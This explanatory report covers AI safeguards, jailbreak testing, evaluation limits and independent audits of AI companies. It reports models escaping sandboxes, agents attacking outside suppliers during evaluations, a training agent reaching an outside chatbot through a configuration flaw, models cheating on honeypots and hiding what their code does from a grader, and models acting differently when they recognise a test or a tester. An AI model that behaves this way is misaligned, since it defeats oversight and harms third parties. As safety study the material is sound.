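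A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The testers found none against the final version. They also found none against the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty programme did after substantial effort, so the result of such a test depends partly on who does the testing.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

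Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passes some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. This happens when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and the user is told of the switch. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The later versions, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, also run classifiers on every request, and Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

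Being switched to the weaker model by mistake is much less of a problem for a harmless user than being refused, so Anthropic can make the classifiers more cautious. It deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless biology questions through. It said that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

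The hospital request falls into a category that Anthropic calls high-risk dual use. Security professionals routinely do this work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is who is asking and with what authorisation. A classifier cannot reliably determine this, so Fable 5's classifiers aim to block both testers and criminals, at least until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

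Before launch, testers in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An outside partner tried simple harmful requests about cyberattacks, both alone and with each of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and none succeeded.

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Access returned on 1 July, when no universal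 jailbreak was yet known.

### What the agent may touch and who may use it

Permissions limit what an AI agent can do. To attack the hospital, an agent needs a network connection and tools that can run code. The developer, or the business using the agent, can confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that here might contain only a copy of the booking software. The tester can then work on the copy while the agent has no access to the real hospital. The permission layer does not need to interpret anybody's intentions, because it acts on the agent's attempt to open a file or contact an address. It is also ordinary software, and mathematicians can prove some properties of such programs.

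But a sandbox has to be set up correctly. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (August 2026) recorded a case in which Kimi K3 reached the internet from a supposedly secure test environment through a configuration flaw. The escape caused no direct harm.

Account checks can establish who the user is and whether an employer has authorised the work, which is information that classifiers lack. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for selected organisations. A hospital's security contractor might qualify, but an anonymous customer would not. These checks are limited by what the developer knows about its customers. When the June export controls arrived, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

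Developers can also examine traffic afterwards. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that judges each request separately would miss.

### What the UK's testers found

Companies have an interest in reporting strong safeguards, so AISI's results are a useful check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

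The effort needed to break safeguards had risen a great deal, though. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a working attack on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. Other systems of about the same age could still be broken with basic, widely available attacks. AISI also found safeguards much easier to break outside biology.

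AISI compared models' capability, measured by a science test, with their resistance to attack and found that the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). The effort a company put into its defences mattered more. Any developer can choose to make that effort, but a buyer cannot assume that a capable model has good safeguards.

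Later tests showed that strong protection in one area did not carry over to others. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

### A billion requests a day

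When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones each day.

- Harmful requests missed: 1% × 100 = 1
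- Harmless requests blocked: 0.1% × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000

Only 99 of the roughly 1,000,099 blocked requests are harmful, or about one in 10,000. A block is therefore very weak evidence that a user is dangerous, and reporting every blocked user to the police would be absurd. Human review would be expensive, because reading the blocked requests at one minute each would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day. The filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in ten million if even half of the blocked requests were to be harmful.

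If the company loosens the filter, it will annoy fewer people but miss more harmful requests. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes the million mistaken blocks less disruptive, but doesn't reduce their number.

A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests gives less protection against attackers who keep trying. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that treats every request as new cannot respond to this persistence, but a developer can stop many of these people early by noticing repeated attempts and closing the account.

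### Do the layers fail together?

Adding a second filter seems an obvious improvement. Suppose that each of two filters misses 1% of harmful requests and that either one can block a request. If their failures are independent, the combined miss rate is

*1% × 1% = 0.01%*

If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, about one request in 10,000 gets through both. At 100 harmful requests a day, that is about one every 100 days. But if both filters miss exactly the same requests, the combined miss rate is still 1%, so about one gets through every day and the second filter adds expense but no protection.

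Error rates also depend on how the developer combines the filters. If either filter can block a request alone, their false alarms add up, and the service could wrongly block nearly two million requests a day. If both must flag a request to block it, independent filters would wrongly block only about 1,000 a day, but they would miss almost 2% of the harmful requests. A first filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious requests to a better one therefore has to be very sensitive, because the better filter never examines the requests that the first one lets through.

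The failures of real layers probably fall somewhere between independent and completely overlapping. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers. That is a worthwhile gain, but an independent filter that stops 99% of attacks would have let far fewer through. Developers can reduce the overlap by using detectors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an ordinary classifier disagreed about which attacks looked harmful more often than two ordinary classifiers did, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. However, the probe and the classifier learned from the same kinds of examples, so both could miss a danger that those examples don't include.

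Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates is therefore safe only when someone has measured how often the layers fail together. A company that multiplies them without this measurement may overstate its protection a hundredfold, as in the example.

### When the system itself pursues an unwanted goal

The guardrails discussed so far address danger from a person using the model. They work less well if an AI system itself pursues a goal that its developer and user do not want.

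Suppose the hospital's tester is honest and asks the agent only to check the copy of the booking software, but the agent begins attacking an outside supplier because access to the supplier's systems would help it finish. The account check correctly approved the tester, and the request is legitimate, so an input classifier should let it through. Refusal training is unlikely to help, because the developer also relied on training to give the system acceptable goals, and that training has failed. The developer can ban a suspicious customer, but the agent may work for days with valid credentials.

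AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Its later investigation examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software or services it relies on. AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

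A filter for dangerous topics would be a poor remedy, since the evaluation was about hacking. The agents' mistake was to act against people outside the evaluation. Limits on tools and network access address that problem more directly, as does a monitor that compares each action with the assigned task. But these limits are harder to enforce on a system that is better at finding software flaws, because it is also better at finding flaws in its sandbox. A low rate of harmful answers to users is therefore very weak evidence that a developer can contain an agent.

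### Once the weights are public

Anthropic can require every Fable 5 request to pass through its classifiers because the model runs on servers that the company or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, account checks, activity logs or tool restrictions.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but AISI reports that basic techniques can remove it using few resources. Data filtering is harder to undo because whoever holds the model must restore a missing ability as well as stop the refusals. AISI's protein study suggests that further training may still restore the ability. The developer also cannot repair copies that other people have already downloaded, so those copies will keep any serious weakness found after release.

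Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, particularly for organisations that cannot send sensitive code to another company. Moonshot also said it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But this standard is relative, so whenever a closed model becomes better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open one and still meet it.

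Open models also limit how long guardrails on closed models can keep criminals from gaining an ability. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Many attackers can therefore wait a few months for a comparable open model instead of breaking a closed model's safeguards. AISI still sees value in the delay, which it calls an adaptation buffer, because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems and governments time to prepare.

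### Making attacks slow and costly

A guardrail makes harmful requests less likely to succeed and increases the effort needed to get one through, but it does not guarantee that none will succeed. Developers largely accept this. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that they can be detected and stopped before anyone uses them at scale.

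This can be a good defence when monitoring and repair are fast. Suppose an attack takes seven hours of expert work to develop. If the developer finds and blocks it within a day, the attacker must spend another seven hours to regain access, and many criminals would look for an easier target. If the repair takes a month, the same seven hours of work gives the attacker 30 days of access, even though the classifier is just as strong. The Fable 5 episode shows that a company can train a targeted repair in less than three weeks, although the model was offline during that work.

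The defence is most convincing for harms that require continued access, such as a long hacking campaign or thousands of fraudulent messages. It is weaker where one success is enough. For example, a person who obtains accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen still has them after the developer repairs the filter.

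## What testing a model's behaviour can show

When a developer claims that a guardrail works, or that a model is too weak to need one, the evidence usually comes from evaluations. The two main kinds are capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do.

### Building and scoring a test

To test hacking ability, testers might build a hundred small computer networks, plant a weakness in each and hide a secret string of characters behind it. They give the model a command line and a time limit, and a script checks whether the model returns the string. Tests about biology are harder to score because a description of a laboratory procedure can be partly right, so experts usually have to grade the answers against a marking scheme.

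The score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that breaks into a network on 5% of attempts will probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts. The success rate per attempt matters when an attacker's first failure would set off an alarm, while the chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts matters when the attacker can retry freely.

A capability test should push the model as hard as a determined user would. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as one thing they share. Testers therefore improve the prompts, supply good tools and weaken the model's refusals. These changes carry their own risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discloses that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026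 were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test the models' full cyber abilities.

Developers use test results to decide what protection a model needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical finding. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A positive finding like this is solid evidence that a model has a capability, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

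In a propensity test, by contrast, testers must avoid pushing the model towards the behaviour they are looking for. They give the model a task it can finish in an acceptable or unacceptable way, and count how often it does each. A honeypot is a propensity test with a deliberately tempting shortcut, such as an open file containing the answers to a programming task.

Scoring these tests can be difficult, as peralice found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. An automatic grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model had described these solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code, which concealed what the code did. The grader appeared to be at fault until the solutions were inspected more closely.

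### What a clean run rules out

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability *p* of failure, and see no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

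*p ≈ 3/n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would get a clean run less than one time in twenty.

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the test rules out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million uses a day could therefore still fail 30,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure, and at that failure rate the service would still fail about once every ten days.

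The same calculation applies to the self-driving car that covered a million miles without its test driver stepping in. At 95% confidence, that run rules out only rates above three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing the run without a failure, so the maker's claim of a lower rate needs more evidence.

The actual failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. A single failure in 10,000 trials would raise the limit only to about 4.7 in 10,000.

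Three billion trials may be affordable when each is a short question that a computer can grade. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost $3 million. Running that many is infeasible when each trial is a day's work by an agent.

Making the trials independent is also hard. If a program generates 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, and all prompts from the same template produce the same result, the testers have only 50 independent trials, and their upper limit is about 6% rather than 0.03%.

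### When real use differs from the test

The 3/n limit applies to a model's failure rate in real use only if the tests resemble that use. Testers would need to sample prompts, tools and users in roughly the proportions that will occur after release, but they can only guess those proportions beforehand.

In a 2026 study of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, AISI found that only 31% of people in ambiguous situations asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Their questions were also far more varied than machine-written ones. Across 17 text models and six speech models, the wording and context of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. A test built from machine-written questions could therefore precisely measure disclosure in conversations that people rarely have.

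Rare triggers are a more serious problem. A model might misbehave only when a certain combination of topics comes up, which happens in, say, one use in ten million. A random sample of 10,000 uses has about a 0.1% chance of including that combination, but it would occur about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily uses. If testers write their own prompts and never think of the combination, running more trials will not help.

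New tools change how much harm a failure can cause. When OpenAI moves a model out of its closed research environment and lets staff use it, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. The number of agents can change too. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and tests of a single agent are weak evidence of how such a group will behave.

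Longer tasks can expose failures that short tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI described how an agent could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. These tests help catch repeats of known failures but are less useful for finding new ones.

Strictly, the number of trials, *n*, returns to zero whenever the model is updated or its configuration changes. In practice, testers rerun some of the tests and assume that the new version otherwise behaves like the old one. That assumption is sensible after a small change, but a developer who relies on it should state it.

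**Under-elicited abilities** are those the model has but testers failed to bring out. A few dozen testers with a few weeks may miss a technique that one of several million users later finds, or that better tools later make possible.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. "Recognises" here means only that the model's answers or internal states distinguish tests from ordinary use. It does not imply that the model is conscious.

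Tests often contain clues that they are tests. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* describes research in which testers ran models through a scenario and then asked whether it was an evaluation, comparing 162 ways of asking. Models sometimes noticed a tool for submitting answers, an oddly formal user, or words such as "testbed". Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, examine another possible clue. Many safety tests insert text into a conversation as though the model had written it, and the results may be unreliable if the model can detect the insertion.

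When a model recognises a test, this does little harm unless it changes the model's behaviour, and there is growing evidence that it does. In *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher reports that, across about 32,000 runs of six models, a prompt's resemblance to a test predicted changes in refusals more reliably than any mention of testing in the models' written reasoning.

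Recent models may also respond more strongly than older ones to being told that they are being tested. peralice added one line to a honeypot task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds more widely, an obvious benchmark could understate Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

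### Models that recognise the tester

In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models also respond to who is using them. They gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. In the main experiment, they added a short note with the user's name and job.

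The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known AI people, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model was given four tasks with each identity, with 100 items per set-up. It had to predict its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. None of the tasks depended on who the user was.

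The model gave well-known AI people slightly more cautious answers than it gave ordinary users. Its confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower. It marked answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. It also reasoned before answering more often, with a difference of 4 percentage points in the ethical dilemmas. These differences are small but would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001).

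Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence in its predicted conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was 14 points more likely to treat requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Well-known safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects.

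Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In 22 of the 24, the model was less confident in its own conduct with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. They chose Askell because she had a large effect on Claude. That choice may exaggerate the results for Claude models, but it does not explain the same pattern in other companies' models. The identities with the largest effect vary between models. When the researchers tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th.

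Three of the study's four tasks measured stated confidence or grades rather than actions, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the behaviour they tested, so the study does not show that models deceive their testers. But a safety researcher who runs tests from a personal account may be measuring how the model treats safety researchers. Using invented names avoids this but misses any behaviour that appears only with real and important people.

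The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the effect. In the main experiment, the user's identity appeared in the reasoning in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. In the comparison across models, the user's identity appeared in 30% of reasoning records from the older Claude Opus 4.5, but in under 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models, whose behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

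Researchers disagree about the remedy. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants testers to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Real interactions are the best evidence of how a model behaves now, but by the time they reveal a dangerous failure, it may already have harmed someone.

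Before OpenAI lets staff use a new model outside the research environment, it replays records of their past sessions with Codex, its programming assistant, and examines what the new model does, according to 日本時事新聞. Replays contain fewer artificial clues that the session is a test than an invented scenario does. However, once the new model departs from the original session, the testers have to simulate the responses of files, websites and colleagues, and the simulation may reveal that it is a test.

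### Different aims, identical test results

A model that passes every test may have the aims its developer intended, or it may have other aims and behave well only under test conditions. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this second possibility mathematically.

Let θ stand for a full account of how a model would behave in every situation, including any aims that produce the behaviour. A test procedure *E* puts the model through a finite set of situations and produces data *D*. Two models, θ and θ′, are equivalent under *E* if each is equally likely to produce any given data:

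*P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every D that E can produce*

No statistical method can distinguish two such models using test data alone. If a signal indicates testing, one can construct θ′ to copy θ when the signal is present and do something else when it is absent. A perfect score is therefore compatible with both models.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument's strength depends on its premises. The first is that such a model can exist. Santos-Grueiro supports this by using ordinary training methods to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied when the prompt openly signalled a test but not when an equivalent prompt lacked the signal. But the model was deliberately trained to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial training produces such models by accident.

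The second premise is that the model almost never mistakes a test for real use. Santos-Grueiro calls a model "evaluation-aware" if there is any correlation between the signal and testing, but identical test results require much more than that. If a model takes 1% of tests for real use and misbehaves in a tenth of those, it will fail one test in 1,000. Its chance of passing 10,000 independent tests is about 1 in 22,000. Testers can therefore catch more misbehaviour by making tests more realistic. A model that misbehaved only when the signs of real use were overwhelming could still pass every test, though it would also misbehave less often after release.

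The argument also gives no probabilities. Any finite set of observations fits more than one explanation, but scientists still have good reasons to prefer some explanations over others. How seriously we should take θ′ depends on what training tends to produce. The Fable 5.2 result is relevant because a model that cheats less when told about a benchmark is responding to a sign of testing, even if the simplest explanation is that it treats the added line as a hint to behave.

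Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations and put bounds on failures under the tested conditions. The result shows only that good behaviour in tests cannot establish that a model's aims are good in general.

### Reading a model's internal states

The indistinguishability argument also depends on testers seeing only behaviour. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. If θ and θ′ behave identically in a test but compute different things, testers might be able to tell them apart by their activations.

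In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes activations in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include useful information in its description.

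Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal states indicated that it recognised a test, although its written output did not mention one. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* collects Anthropic's figures. The method detected this recognition on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, in 16% of cases in a safety test involving destructive coding, and in under 1% of real sessions.

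Testers could use such readings to exclude trials that the model appeared to recognise as tests. If the model passed all 10,000 trials but recognised 26% of them as tests, only 7,400 would count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3 to about 4 in 10,000. This assumes that the method detects every case of recognition and that the remaining trials resemble real use.

The method does not yet justify that much trust. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can be plausible and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other techniques. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents usually failed to identify the hidden motive, but according to RoboRhythms they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% using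 older interpretability tools.

A suspicious internal state is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but finding none is only weak reassurance. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which companies do not always give outsiders.

### From test results to a safety case

Test results alone do not show that a developer should release a model. A safety case adds the argument for release by setting out which results and assumptions together support it.

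OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

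On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out requirements for three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI will halt training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞. The safety argument changes at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, filters and investigations of misuse.

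An invented example shows how such an argument might work. A company wants to let staff use an agent that can read confidential files, and needs to show that the agent will rarely send them outside without anyone noticing. In 10,000 clean trials the agent never tried to, so the upper limit is 3 attempts per 10,000 sessions. In separate tests, a monitor missed 1% of attempts. Multiplying the two gives

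*3/10,000 × 1/100 = 3 in a million*

With 100,000 sessions a day, the company would expect at most about one unnoticed leak every three days. It can then decide whether to accept that rate or add another safeguard, such as blocking unfamiliar destinations.

Both numbers are reliable only if the tests resemble real use. If the agent recognises tests, it may attempt more leaks in real use than the trials suggest, and it may disguise them better, so that the monitor misses more than 1%. One false assumption would then undermine two pieces of evidence that look separate. A good safety case should identify such shared assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

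日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, and that OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. The Transluce results suggest that models increasingly don't write such things down, so a case that relies on readable reasoning may weaken with each new model.

A safety case must also cover the whole response to a failure, not just the part easiest to measure. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Its new control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if staff had taken as long to give the order, so OpenAI's decision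 to stop such jobs automatically probably matters more.

Somebody also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on what a model can do and the other on how well its safeguards work. A group of senior staff reviews both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. The leaders can reject the advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who write, review and approve the safety case therefore all work for a company that gains from releasing the model, and they may find it easier to accept a doubtful assumption than to delay a launch.

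## Independent audits of AI companies

In an independent audit, someone who does not gain from the launch of an AI system examines the company's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. The leading AI companies only began to let evaluators work inside their offices in the autumn of 2026, so there are few finished audits to judge the method by.

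### From claim to opinion

An audit starts with a claim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) examined that claim in what it calls an external review, which went through most stages of an audit on a small scale.

Next, the auditor needs a standard to judge the claim against. Accountants have detailed rules for valuing a warehouse, but no rulebook defines a "very low" risk of catastrophe. METR therefore looked at whether Anthropic had reasoned rigorously and presented its evidence properly. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

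The auditor then needs access to non-public information. Anthropic gave METR such material for the review, and METR also used information from an earlier review. A full audit would need much more, including access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company divides up its computing power. To limit leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive information to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

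Gathering evidence is the slowest stage. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

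METR agreed with the report's conclusion but did not think that the report adequately supported it. METR's own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 pointed towards low risk, and so did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

An auditor can confirm that a company's evidence supports its claim, or that the claim is probably true, and either can hold without the other. Saying only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic doesn't distinguish between the two. Whether the evidence supports the claim matters more for the next model, because a company that reached the right answer by weak reasoning may get the next one wrong.

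The last stage of an audit is publication and follow-up, without which a company can ignore the auditors' findings. METR published its original review together with an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, and both describe METR's methods. METR promised another update if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

### What auditors can and cannot find out

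Audits are most reliable when they cover records and procedures. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release, whether staff raised objections and whether the filters on its servers match those in its documents. They can also rerun a test to see whether the score is the same. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR team at Anthropic that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

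Auditors usually check only a sample, so they can miss violations. Suppose a company did 500 training runs in a year and skipped a required safety check on five of them. Auditors who pick 50 runs at random have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. They would need to examine about 225 runs to have a 95% chance.

These figures apply only if the company hands over a complete list. If it leaves off the five runs, the auditors can examine every run on the list and still find nothing wrong. Interviews, invoices, electricity bills or an unhappy employee may reveal the omission, but auditors who get all their evidence from the company cannot rule out concealment.

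An audit can show that a model behaved well when it was tested and that the company had sensible procedures for the future, but not that the company will follow those procedures when a rival is about to launch a model. Auditors' tests also have the same limits as anyone else's, including the possibility that a model recognises that it is being tested.

The hardest problem is a danger that no standard mentions, because an auditor may complete a checklist correctly and still miss it. Evaluators disagree about how to deal with this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that this is the wrong place to start, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to check and leave out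 important questions. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

Apollo's method gives a clearer answer, and a company that has to write down a precise claim may notice its weak points. But the method works best once people know which claims matter. For risks as poorly understood as loss of control, Cotra's open-ended method seems more likely to find something new, although it rarely produces the pass or fail that a regulator or an insurer would want.

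### Four assurance levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its AI Assurance Level, or AAL.

| Level | What auditors examine | What confidence it supports | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a few weeks, relying heavily on information from the company | As much as the best current practice; auditors could miss undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
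| AAL-2 | More non-public information and the risks of the company as a whole | More, because auditors depend less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | High, but short of ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible; companies should run early pilots |
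| AAL-4 | The same range, with means of detecting deception by the company | Enough to rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 largely means auditing companies rather than products. A developer's most dangerous model may be one that only its staff use, and that model's safety may depend on who can switch off a monitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes this wider view and examines whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR used its own evaluations and information from the companies, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each product launch.

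AAL-4 would need tools that do not exist yet. An auditor can rule out serious deception only by knowing that the company's records are complete and unaltered. The company runs the computers that produce those records, and an engineer who can write to a log can often edit it. Formally verified logging software would help, but someone would have to install it throughout the company's data centres and make sure no computers ran without it. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for the research.

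These levels grade the audit, not the company. A company could do badly in an excellent AAL-2 audit while a rival passed a shallow AAL-1 audit. Readers who saw only a headline that both had "completed independent audits" would not know the level or the result of either audit.

### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three American state laws on frontier models that requires annual independent audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

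The value of the Illinois audits will depend on the standard auditors use. An auditor who checks a company only against its own safety framework can establish whether the company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were good enough. A company with a vague framework might even pass more easily than one with a strict framework.

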